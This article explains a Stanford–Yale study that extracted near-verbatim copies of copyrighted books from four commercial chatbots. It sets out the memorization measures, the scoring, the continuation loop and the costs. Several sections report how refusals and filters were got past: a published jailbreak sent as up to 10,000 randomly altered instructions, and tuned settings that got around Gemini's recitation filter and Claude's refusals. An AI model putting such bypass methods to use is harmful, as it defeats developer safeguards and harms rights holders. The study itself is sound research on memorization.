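# How the Stanford–Yale team extracted whole books from commercial chatbots

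## What was known about memorized books before August 2025

In August and September 2025 Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang, researchers at Stanford and Yale, tested whether four commercial language models would reproduce books from their training data. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked repeatedly for more, and measured how much of the book came back nearly word for word. They reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the entire text of four books, two of them under copyright, while most of the other runs recovered a tenth of the book or less.

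### How a model comes to hold a text

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and 100 English words come to about 130 to 140 tokens. To write, the program chooses one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

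The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report of May 2025, illustrates training with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Other books also contain the words "There are few", so the model has to spread its probability over several continuations. A dozen words later, perhaps only one text in the training data still fits. If the model is trained on that text often enough, each correct token can become close to certain.

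The Office cites a demonstration that uses Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Meta's Llama 3 gave "green" a probability of 20% after "Colorless", and gave each later word more than 90%. General knowledge of English would not make "sleep" a likely word after "green ideas", so the model must have learned the sequence from copies of the sentence.

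Researchers say a model has memorized a training text when its weights encode that text in a way that lets someone recover it from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay written for lawyers, count a text as memorized only if an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be recovered. By this definition, a model that can only summarize a novel's plot or imitate its style has not memorized the novel. They use the word "extraction" only for deliberately prompting a model to output such a copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes extraction as an observable consequence of memorization. A long passage that is extracted must have been in the weights, but failing to extract a passage does not show that it is absent, because a better prompt might produce it.

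### The 50-token test

The usual test for memorization goes back to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022). They took passages from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of freely available models, showed the model everything but the last 50 tokens, and counted a success only if it produced those 50 tokens exactly. In the version that is now standard, researchers split a 100-token passage in half. They prompt the model with the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and check whether it produces the other 50, called the target suffix. The suffix is about 38 words long, and even one wrong comma counts as a failure. Developers have used the test in their reports on new models, and *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still treats it as the common measure.

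Carlini and colleagues found that memorization grew with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prefix. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of their test passages after 50 tokens of prefix and 65% after 450. They had deliberately loaded this sample with duplicated passages, and they put the figure for the training data as a whole at 1% or more. To check for lucky guessing, they tested GPT-2 on the same passages. It completed about 6%, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on different data, completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, which a competent model can continue without having been trained on them.

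Why stop at 50 tokens? The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose a model has learned a book so well that it gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at every step. It would then produce 50 correct tokens in a row with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. The probability falls to 37% for 100 tokens, and to 0.004%, or about one in 23,000, for 1,000 tokens, which is two or three pages of a novel. To have an even chance of reproducing 100,000 tokens without an error, the model would need an average probability of about 0.999993 per token.

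This arithmetic applies to a model that draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A researcher who controls the model can instead make it choose the most probable token every time, and then a passage in which each token has a probability of 0.99 comes out whole on every attempt. The method of choosing tokens, called the decoding method, therefore matters a great deal for long texts. The standard of success also matters, because a copy of a novel with one wrong word on each page fails an exact-match test, though most readers would still call it a copy.

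### Whole books from open-weight models

Most work in this field had reported averages over random passages. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied individual books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and texts from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had acknowledged using to train its first Llama models. Cooper and Liang, another member of the team, later tested the commercial models.

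With a model's weights, a researcher can read its probabilities directly, without generating text. Cooper and colleagues moved a 100-token window through each book and calculated, at each position, the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, or an average of one success in a thousand tries. Chance alone produces probabilities far below this threshold. For one book published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training, no passage reached even a ten-trillionth of one percent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

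Cooper and colleagues posted the first version of the study, which covered 13 models, on May 18, 2025. An expanded version covers 14 models and 200 books. The researchers drew half of the books at random and picked the other half, which includes popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. For most books, they found almost no memorized text. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most text overall, had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. But the same model had memorized all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs against Meta. Each figure is the share of the book's text in target suffixes that have at least the stated probability.

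| Model | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Harry Potter*, 10% or more | *Harry Potter*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% | 0.34% |

At the study's own threshold of 0.1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B reaches about 96.3%.

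All three models had Books3 in their training data, and the two Llama models are almost the same size, so neither a book's presence in the data nor a model's size determines how much of the book the model memorizes. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, but 4% in a DeepSeek model of similar size and 6% in one from Alibaba. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices, of which the handling of duplicate texts is the best understood. Low coverage can also reflect the use of short prefixes. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with prefixes of 50 tokens to nearly 80% with prefixes of 800.

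Even high coverage does not make a book extractable in practice, because each 50-token piece requires the 50 tokens before it, so a person using this method would need half the book to get the other half. In April 2025, Ma, Domingo and colleagues had given a first answer, in *Memorization*, to the separate question of whether a model could continue by itself. Starting with the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, they used Llama 3 70B to rebuild the whole book with very high similarity to the original. They could not do this for every book, and their success rates rose with a book's popularity, probably because the training data held more copies of popular books.

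Cooper and colleagues then did the same with a book still under copyright. The abstract of their May version reports only that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* "almost entirely". The regeneration came in a later version, and The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) dates the finding to the summer of 2025. The researchers supplied a fragment of the novel's first line and let the model continue, feeding its own output back to it and dropping the oldest text as they went. They decoded with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and settles on the most probable, so the same start always leads to the same result. Their only recurring intervention was to insert the next chapter's number at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop.

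The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, with an occasional missing line. Cooper and colleagues call it an extreme case, unrepresentative of most books they tested. Still, it shows that nearly all of a novel can be extracted with a prompt of a few words, since the researchers added only the chapter numbers along the way.

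### Why commercial models were a separate question

A production model is one that a company sells as a service, through a chat page or a programming interface, with safeguards around it. The results for Llama could not be assumed to hold for such models, partly because what one company's model has memorized is poor evidence of what another's has. Llama, DeepSeek and Alibaba's model, for example, differed in how much of *The Alchemist* they had memorized.

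The standard 50-token test also tends to fail on commercial chatbots, whether or not they have memorized the passage. The Llama models that Cooper and colleagues used had been trained to do little more than predict the next token. Companies train their commercial models further to act as conversational assistants, and an assistant given half a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* may name the novel or comment on the prose instead of completing the sentence. Ma and colleagues had some evidence that memorized text survives this further training. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 had protections against reciting its training data, and changing a tiny fraction of its weights undid them, which suggests that, at least in that model, the protections hid the memorized text without removing it.

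Outsiders usually cannot see a production model's probabilities either, so they cannot survey a book passage by passage as Cooper and colleagues did for Llama. They also cannot switch on beam search, because the company controls the decoding and exposes only a few settings. They have to rely on random sampling, which makes a long exact copy improbable even from a model that has memorized the book very well. An imperfect copy is still possible, but researchers then need a way to decide how closely it must match the book.

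A company may also train its model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, or add an output filter, a check outside the model that blocks or cuts off certain replies. With these safeguards in place, a chatbot's refusal to recite a book could mean either that it has not memorized the book or that a safeguard stopped it, whereas extracting the text shows that the model memorized it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) had already reported the recovery of short training passages from ChatGPT.

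### What the companies said

In 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments on generative AI. OpenAI replied that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from," as quoted in The Atlantic. Google told the Office that there is "no copy of the training data" in the model itself. Meta wrote that models learn patterns and relationships and do not store copyrighted data, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*.

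In a second round of comments, OpenAI conceded that a model can on rare occasions output an excerpt word for word, and called this "a bug, not a feature" that developers work to prevent. Meta pointed to a study that had found a memorization rate of about one percent in one model. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in its 2025 report that one percent of a training set may not be trivial, given how large these sets are. Such an average also gives a rights holder very little information, since Llama 3.1 70B had a lower average on Books3 and had still memorized all of *1984*.

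OpenAI's and Google's statements are defensible in a narrow sense. OpenAI described a model's weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships among tokens, which is accurate, and the weights don't contain a file of readable prose. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the patterns in the weights can be abstract or extremely specific, and that at the specific end "the pattern is the memorized training data." By their definition, a model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct the text from it. Llama 3.1 70B plainly met that definition for *Harry Potter*. But OpenAI and Google had been describing their own models, and the Llama result didn't directly prove anything about those.

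When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes, after prompts that ran from a sentence to several paragraphs. OpenAI's other defence, made in January 2024, was that the newspaper had either told the model to recite the articles or picked its examples from many attempts, and that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint by saying that any text, including that day's *Times*, can be found in a toothpick if you measure it at exactly the right point and convert the length into letters. An elaborate enough prompt can supply the text it appears to extract, but that objection does not fit a case like the Llama experiment, where the prompt was a fragment of one line and the output ran to 304 pages.

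OpenAI also wrote in January 2024 that it was continually making its systems more resistant to such attempts and had already made much progress in its recent models. Outsiders could have tested that claim by trying to extract a whole book, but the earlier attacks on production models that Ahmed and colleagues review did not target long copyrighted texts.

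## Testing whether a chatbot would continue a book's opening lines

Ahmed and colleagues ran all their tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025 so that they could try the same books on all four models before the companies changed the models. In the first phase, they gave a model a few words from the start of a book and checked whether it could supply the next few. In the second phase, they asked for the rest of the book, but only if the model had passed the first.

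### Four models and thirteen books

The four models' training data ends between June 2024 (GPT-4.1) and January 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), according to their developers, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 in between. The newest of the thirteen books came out in 2012, so all of them were old enough to be in every model's training data. None of the four companies has published a list of what it trained on, but Ahmed and colleagues concluded from public statements and court cases that the training data very likely included books.

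Eleven of the books are in copyright in the United States: the first and fourth Harry Potter novels, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. The researchers also tried a novel from July 2025, which none of the models could have memorized.

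The researchers compared each model's output with the book's text in Books3, the pirated collection that the Llama study had also used. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the Books3 file of the first Harry Potter book has British spellings and ends with the first chapter of the second book. A model that had learned a different edition would score lower in a word-for-word comparison, even if it reproduced that edition perfectly.

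The researchers picked most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a lot of their text. In the expanded version of the Llama study, the model's coverage of twelve of the thirteen books ranges from 10% for *The Da Vinci Code* to 96% for the first Harry Potter book. Its coverage of the thirteenth, Courtney Milan's historical romance *The Duchess War*, is 0.09%.

These thirteen books are unusual. Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books in the Llama study. All thirteen come from the half of that sample that Cooper and colleagues chose by hand; they drew the other half at random. They included popular titles in the hand-picked half because they suspected that models would memorize more of them. So the thirteen books were selected twice, first for fame or some other point of interest and then, with few exceptions, because at least one model had memorized them.

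Testing thirteen widely copied and quoted books was a sensible way to find out whether anyone could extract a whole book from a commercial model, since one success would show that it was possible. The test cannot show what fraction of books is at risk. Even if a model reproduces four of the thirteen, we cannot infer how much of the average novel it would reproduce, because the average novel has far fewer copies and quotations online. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not support conclusions about memorization and extraction more generally.

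Because the selection was based on Llama, it would also mostly leave out any books that Claude or Gemini had memorized but Llama had not.

### How the researchers scored a reply

For each book, the researchers took a short opening passage, or seed, usually the first sentence or two. They split it into a prefix, which they showed to the model, and a target suffix, which they held back. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* illustrates this with the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, in which the Dursleys are proud to be perfectly normal. The researchers prompted the model with an instruction to continue the text exactly as in the original, followed by the prefix. They then looked for the suffix in the model's reply.

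They needed a looser standard than the 50-token test, which requires a perfect match. Their score, *s*, depends on the longest unbroken run of words that the reply shares with the target suffix:

$$s = \frac{\text{length of the longest shared run, in words}}{\text{length of the target suffix, in words}}$$

A score of 1 means that the reply contains the whole suffix, and the pass mark was 0.6. If the target suffix is 20 words long and the longest matching run in the reply is 13 words, the score is 13/20, or 0.65, and the model passes. If the longest run is 11 words, the score is 0.55 and the model fails.

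Because the run has to be unbroken, the position of an error matters as well as the number of errors. A reply that gets 19 of the 20 words right fails if the wrong word is the ninth, tenth, eleventh or twelfth, because neither correct stretch reaches 12 words. It passes if the wrong word is anywhere else. Text outside the run doesn't affect the score, so a model can also pass by getting the first 12 words right and the rest wrong.

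Ahmed and colleagues chose 0.6 as the cut-off for continuing because they found in early trials that the second phase was not feasible after a lower score. They did not base it on a calculation of how likely a match would be by chance.

The researchers define the score in words, but their published figures suggest that their program may have counted characters. They report scores to six decimal places, which is precise enough to work out the length of the suffix. GPT-4.1's score on the first Harry Potter book, 0.914474, equals 139/152, and no fraction with a smaller denominator gives the same figure. A suffix of 152 words would be a long paragraph, which does not fit a seed of one or two sentences. A suffix of 152 characters would be about 27 words long, and a model could pass with about 16 words in a row. The other published scores point to suffixes of similar length. Counting characters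 would make the first phase an easier test than the definition suggests.

The researchers did not count a pass as extraction. They made claims about extraction only after the second phase, when they had much longer stretches of text to compare.

People quote the opening lines of famous novels in many places, so a model could learn the start of *1984* without training on the novel itself, and may be unable to reproduce much of the rest. Cooper and colleagues found something similar in Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, and could extract text from only four small areas of the book. Those areas contained widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

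### Refusals and the number of attempts

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not refuse the plain instruction for any of the thirteen books, and both passed the test on twelve of them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused to continue the opening lines, so the researchers used a published jailbreak on them. For each book, they sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the instruction and stopped when a reply reached the pass mark. This was the first jailbreak they tried, and because it worked immediately, they did not look for a more sophisticated one.

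The table gives the best score for each book, with the attempt number in brackets. Where a model failed, the researchers continued to the limit of 10,000 attempts without getting a better reply. The second column shows coverage in Llama 3.1 70B. Llama had memorized the whole novel *1984*, but the coverage figure is lower than one might expect, partly because the Books3 file includes a foreword and an appendix that Llama had not memorized.

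| Book | Llama 3.1 70B coverage | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, first book | 96.3% | 1.00 (258) | 0.91 (5,179) |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.8% | 1.00 (6) | 1.00 (5) |
| *Harry Potter*, fourth book | 88.7% | 1.00 (6) | 1.00 (1,405) |
| *Frankenstein* | 83.5% | 1.00 (43) | 1.00 (24) |
| *1984* | 81.2% | 1.00 (6) | 1.00 (183) |
| *The Hobbit* | 68.7% | 1.00 (23) | 1.00 (24) |
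| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 41.3% | 0.61 (6) | 0.61 (213) |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 39.4% | 1.00 (6) | 0.97 (7,842) |
| *Catch-22* | 15.6% | 1.00 (23) | failed: 0.53 (2,196) |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.2% | 1.00 (23) | 0.88 (9,949) |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 1.00 (6) | 1.00 (42) |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 0.65 (2,143) | failed: 0.28 (3,497) |
| *The Duchess War* | 0.09% | failed | failed |

On the first Harry Potter book, Claude needed 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 needed 5,179. Ahmed and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 "almost always" required far more attempts than Claude, often 10 to 1,000 times as many. "Almost always" is a little strong, because on three of the ten books where both models passed, GPT-4.1 needed about as many attempts as Claude or fewer. It needed one more than Claude on *The Hobbit*, one fewer on *The Great Gatsby*, and 24 to Claude's 43 on *Frankenstein*. On most of the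 other books, the difference is very large. GPT-4.1 passed on *The Hunger Games* only 51 attempts before the limit, while Claude passed on its 23rd attempt.

Luck alone can produce a twentyfold difference in the number of attempts, which is about the size of the gap on the first Harry Potter book. If each altered instruction had one chance in 1,000 of working, about one search in ten would succeed within 105 attempts, and another one in ten would take more than 2,300. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for *A Game of Thrones*, where GPT-4.1 needed about 1,300 times as many attempts as Claude.

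Claude's column shows that it passed on the sixth attempt for six books and on the 23rd for three more. The researchers' program can replay its random alterations in the same order, so the sixth attempt probably used the same altered instruction each time. If so, these are not six independent measurements of how hard it was to get past Claude's safeguards, because one version of the instruction happened to work for half of the twelve books on which Claude passed.

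An attempt can fail because the model refuses or because it complies but gets the words wrong, so a high attempt count could reflect either strong safeguards or poor memorization of the passage. Claude's counts do not follow Llama's coverage at all closely. Claude took 6 attempts for *Beloved*, where Llama's coverage was 12.5%, and 258 for the first Harry Potter book, where it was 96.3%.

Claude's counts don't follow copyright status either. Claude needed more attempts for *Frankenstein* (1818), which is in the public domain, than for *1984* or the fourth Harry Potter book. GPT-4.1's counts for the two public-domain books were among its lowest, which would fit a safeguard that is stricter about copyrighted text. But its count for the copyrighted *The Hobbit* was the same as for *Frankenstein*, and two public-domain books are too few to establish a pattern.

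The researchers warn against using their results to rank the four models' resistance to extraction. They tried only one jailbreak, and they did not use it on Gemini or Grok because they didn't need to. The first phase shows only that, for twelve well-known books, Gemini and Grok had no working safeguard against a direct request to continue the opening, and that the safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 usually failed against a simple, cheap method.

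### The books that did not get through

Of the 52 pairings of four models with thirteen books, 46 passed. No model continued *The Duchess War* well enough to pass, and GPT-4.1 also failed on *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*.

Gemini and Grok refused no requests in the first phase, so they must have failed on *The Duchess War* because their continuations did not match the book closely enough. This suggests that neither model had memorized the opening, even though the novel is in Books3, which had been available for download since 2020. Safeguards could also have contributed to the failures of Claude and GPT-4.1, but the simplest explanation is again that the models had not memorized the passage. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of the book either.

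GPT-4.1's best reply for *Catch-22* scored 0.53, meaning it reproduced more than half of the hidden suffix in a single unbroken run. A model is unlikely to do that by chance, and if the pass mark had been 0.5, the researchers would have gone on to the second phase. On *The Da Vinci Code*, GPT-4.1 never scored above 0.28, and even Claude passed only narrowly, with 0.65 after 2,143 attempts.

*The Catcher in the Rye* was also close to the threshold. Claude and GPT-4.1 both scored 0.608392 on it, so their longest correct runs were the same length. Two models from different companies are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same point by coincidence. More likely, the Books3 file differs there, perhaps by a punctuation mark, from the version both models had learned. If so, the score understates how well they had memorized the passage.

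A model could fail the first phase and still have memorized later chapters, because the main tests started only from a book's opening, which may be a part the model can't reproduce. Memorization can be very uneven within a single text. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Coates's essays with prefixes of up to 800 tokens, they could extract most of the book, but there were some long stretches they could not extract at any prefix length they tried.

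## Requesting the rest of the book piece by piece

In the second phase, a program keeps asking the model for more text and saves whatever comes back. Ahmed and colleagues ran this phase on every pairing that had passed the first, except GPT-4.1 on *The Great Gatsby*.

### The loop and its stopping rules

The program starts from the conversation that passed the first phase. That conversation contains the instruction (for Claude and GPT-4.1, the jailbreak that had worked), the prefix, and the model's first reply. The program then repeats three steps:

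1. It asks the model to continue the text.
2. It adds the reply to the end of the conversation.
3. It checks whether to stop, and if not, it returns to step 1.

The program stops if the reply contains a refusal or a phrase that suggests the end of a book, such as "THE END" or "About the Author", if the company's server returns an error, or if the number of requests reaches a limit. The limit was between 200 and 600, depending on the model. The program then joins all the replies in order, starting with the one from the first phase, and the researchers compare the resulting text with the book.

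The prefix was the only text from the book that the researchers supplied. Later requests contained no information about the book, so any passage from the middle of a novel that appears in the output came from the model. In early trials with Claude, the program detected the end of a book by looking for its last sentence. The researchers replaced that sentence with general phrases so that the procedure would not depend on any of the book's text beyond the prefix.

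The program cannot detect whether the model is still reproducing the book or has begun inventing text. Claude's run on *Beloved* reached the limit of 600 requests and cost $189.20, more than any other run, although almost none of the output matched the novel.

The check for refusals is also crude. It looks for phrases such as "unable to" and "I cannot", which characters in novels use too. Any false alarm would have ended a run early and reduced the amount of text recovered.

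### Why the researchers asked for short pieces

A single request could not have returned a whole novel of ordinary length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can write at most 64,000 tokens in one reply, according to CloudPrice's price listing *Claude 3 7 Sonnet*, and its output for the first Harry Potter book was about 118,000 tokens. Models also tend to stop at natural breaks, as Llama 3.1 70B did at the ends of chapters. Cooper and colleagues had to insert chapter numbers to get Llama past these breaks. In the loop for commercial models, the next request to continue serves the same purpose.

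Another reason the researchers give is that an exact continuation becomes less probable as it gets longer. That is true, but it doesn't show that splitting the text helps, because a model is as likely to get two 50-token pieces right in succession as to get all 100 tokens right in one reply. Short pieces help in practice because the researchers lose only the current piece when a reply goes wrong or breaks off.

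### Settings and safeguards

Temperature, one of the few settings that the companies let users control, determines how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The researchers set it to 0 for all four models so that each would take the most probable token at every step. This removes most of the difficulty with random sampling, though a commercial service may still answer the same request differently.

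Setting the temperature to 0 is still a weaker method than the beam search used on Llama, because beam search can drop a continuation that starts badly. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable token at each step and can't change it later. If that token is wrong, the program adds the mistake to the conversation, and the model has to continue from it. In most runs, the output matched at least part of the first chapter and then diverged from the book.

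For each model, the researchers tuned the other settings to recover as much text as possible, then used those settings for all of that model's books. They tuned Claude's and Gemini's settings largely on the first Harry Potter book, so those settings may suit it better than the other eleven books. A later sweep of Gemini's settings did recover more text from some of the others.

The team also used tuning to get past safeguards. In early trials, Gemini continued a book for a number of requests, then returned empty replies with a link to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for programmers, lists "recitation" among the reasons a reply may end and defines it as output that may repeat a source. On another page for developers, Google writes that the citation data attached to a reply can mark passages "recited" from copyrighted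 material in the model's training data. The people who built this safeguard evidently expected the model to reproduce some of its training data, whatever Google had told the U.S. Copyright Office.

The safeguard can also block legitimate replies. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum about a later Gemini model, a developer complained that the safeguard kept cutting off a legal assistant's answers about contracts, leases and court reports that users had uploaded themselves. A stricter safeguard would probably block more legitimate replies.

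Claude also sometimes refused to continue in early trials, even though the jailbreak had worked in the first phase. The researchers changed settings for both models until the loop ran. In the runs they report, Claude never refused to continue, and Gemini only occasionally returned an empty reply. These runs therefore show what a persistent user could obtain after some experimenting, and a first attempt might well have produced less.

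### How the runs ended

All nine of GPT-4.1's runs ended in a refusal. On the first Harry Potter book, the refusal came after 31 requests, and the last reply before it was "That is the end of Chapter One." The researchers say GPT-4.1 tended to refuse at the end of the first chapter, but for some books it stopped much sooner. The joined text is 340 words for *Beloved*, 206 for the fourth Harry Potter book and 132 for *The Hunger Games*. A refusal is weak evidence of whether the model has memorized the rest of the book, and the researchers recovered more text from GPT-4.1 when they started again at each chapter.

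Grok 3 refused only once, on the 24th request for more of *1984*. After producing text from the novel word for word, it declined to go on and offered a continuation of its own that "respects the source material". Some of its other runs reached the limit of 300 requests. Others ended in server errors and might otherwise have recovered more text.

Claude often wrote "THE END" when it had reproduced a whole book. Eight of its twelve runs stopped before the limit. None of them ended in a refusal, so each must have stopped because of an end phrase or a server error. Claude had not always reached the end of the book when a run stopped early. Its run on *The Catcher in the Rye* ended after 148 requests and about 26,000 words, while the novel has about 74,000.

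The other four runs reached the limit, which mattered most for long books. The 600 requests to Claude for the fourth Harry Potter book produced 96,703 words, less than half of the novel's 198,267, so the output would have been incomplete even if every word had matched. For *The Hobbit*, the researchers raised the limit to 1,000 because the output was still matching the book.

The researchers also tried the procedure informally in the chat pages that ordinary customers use. In ChatGPT, they recovered the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not do reliably through OpenAI's programming interface. The procedure also worked in Claude's chat page. The researchers left these trials out of their results, but they suggest that their reported figures may understate how much text can be extracted from the public versions. The ChatGPT trial is weak evidence for this because it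 covers only one book, which is in the public domain.

### Why the loop was expensive

Companies charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Claude's programming interface doesn't carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so a program has to send the full history each time, according to *Messages examples*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. The second request for more text therefore includes the first new piece, and the 480th includes the first 479.

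Claude's run on the first Harry Potter book took 480 requests, and each reply was about 250 tokens long. The total input should therefore have been roughly

$$250 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 479) \approx \frac{250 \times 480^2}{2} = 28.8 \text{ million tokens}$$

The researchers recorded 29.0 million input tokens. The same calculation, using each run's average reply length, comes within 4% of the recorded input for ten of Claude's twelve books. The exceptions are the fourth Harry Potter book and *The Hobbit*, where the recorded input is much lower than the calculated figure. By the end of the *Hobbit* run, the replies totaled about 250,000 tokens, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet can read only 200,000 at a time, so the program cannot have resent everything.

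The total input grows with the square of the number of requests, so long books cost disproportionately more. Claude reproduced nearly all of both *The Great Gatsby* and *1984*, but *1984* took 1.7 times as many requests and cost 2.8 times as much ($113.12 against $39.85). The earlier loop for Llama avoided this problem by dropping the oldest text, which limited the input at each step.

CloudPrice lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the text Claude wrote for the first Harry Potter book would cost $1.77, and the input, which was nearly all repetition, would cost about $87. The researchers put the run's cost at $119.97, about $31 more than the total at list prices.

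The researchers attribute the difference to a charge for long requests that they could not find explained in the published prices. Elsewhere in its documentation, Anthropic describes a higher rate for requests of more than 200,000 tokens, but this conversation never exceeded about 120,000. The figure is also an estimate, since Anthropic reported costs by the day and the researchers divided each day's bill among the runs according to the tokens they used. Six of Claude's twelve runs were within 1% of the list price, while the other six, including this one, were 30% to 35% above it.

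The researchers recorded these figures for the first Harry Potter book. The word counts cover all the joined text, including any that doesn't match the novel.

| Model | Requests for more | Input tokens | Output tokens | Words in joined text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | 28,987,543 | 117,843 | 78,422 | $119.97 |
| Grok 3 | 52 | 2,112,619 | 24,474 | 72,078 | $8.16 |
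| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | 207,589 | 104,955 | 75,935 | $2.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 364,599 | 79,825 | 4,315 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1's run was cheap mainly because it ended so soon. Claude, Grok and Gemini all produced more than 70,000 words, yet Claude's run cost almost 15 times as much as Grok's and 49 times as much as Gemini's.

Those ratios are less reliable than they look, because some of the token counts do not fit the texts. Grok's 24,474 output tokens would make about 18,000 words, a quarter of the text the researchers scored, so the record seems to leave out much of the run. If so, the true cost was well above $8.16. Resending the whole conversation to Gemini 171 times would have taken about 9 million input tokens, more than 40 times the recorded number, so either the program sent much less of the conversation or the count leaves out most of the repeated text.

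GPT-4.1's 79,825 output tokens would make about 59,000 words, but the scored text has 4,315. The cost records probably include other trials, because they also list charges for GPT-4.1 on *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*, which never reached the second phase. OpenAI's billing service was down when the researchers wanted to check the charges, so they estimated the $1.37 from token counts. The estimate falls to $0.83 if OpenAI applied its discount for repeated input.

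The twelve runs on Claude cost about $1,283 in total, compared with less than $7 for the twelve on Gemini. The researchers give cost as one reason they did not test more books.

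## How near-verbatim recall was calculated

At the end of each run, the researchers compared the Books3 file of the novel with the model's joined replies. They expressed the result as a percentage called near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, which is the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in long, closely matching passages, in the book's order.

### Why simpler measures would not work

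An exact-match test is too strict for a text this long. In one passage from *The Catcher in the Rye*, Grok 3 wrote "kick" where the novel has "bang" and "Spencer" where it has "Spencer'd", but copied the sentences around those words exactly.

Counting every word that the two texts share is too lax. Python's documentation of *difflib*, a standard set of tools for comparing texts, describes a similarity ratio of this kind:

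$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

*M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. Identical texts score 1, but two unrelated novels would still score well above 0, because a program can line up many common words, such as "the", "and" and "of", in the same order.

Chatbots make this problem worse because, after they stop reproducing a book, they often go on writing about the same characters and events. When asked for more of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a fight between a knight, Ser Waymar, and the pale creatures that attack him in the novel's prologue. The passage shares words such as "pale", "tall" and "gaunt" with the novel. Ahmed and colleagues searched the book for phrases from two samples of this text and concluded that neither sample was copied.

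Cooper and colleagues could run Python's comparison program unchanged on the whole of Llama's *Harry Potter* because the copy was so close that chance matches hardly mattered. Ahmed and colleagues write that reusing that procedure on the commercial models would have been invalid, since their copies were usually less exact. They kept the program for finding matches and added rules for deciding which to count.

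### Cleaning up the two texts

The researchers first removed differences in formatting, because they did not know what format the companies' copies of the books had. They made the same changes to the book and to the output:

- Curly quotation marks and apostrophes became straight ones.
- Different kinds of dash became a single kind.
- Different ways of writing an ellipsis became three plain dots.
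- The underscores that mark italics in many Books3 files disappeared, leaving the words between them.
- Capital letters became lower case, because some outputs had irregular capitals.

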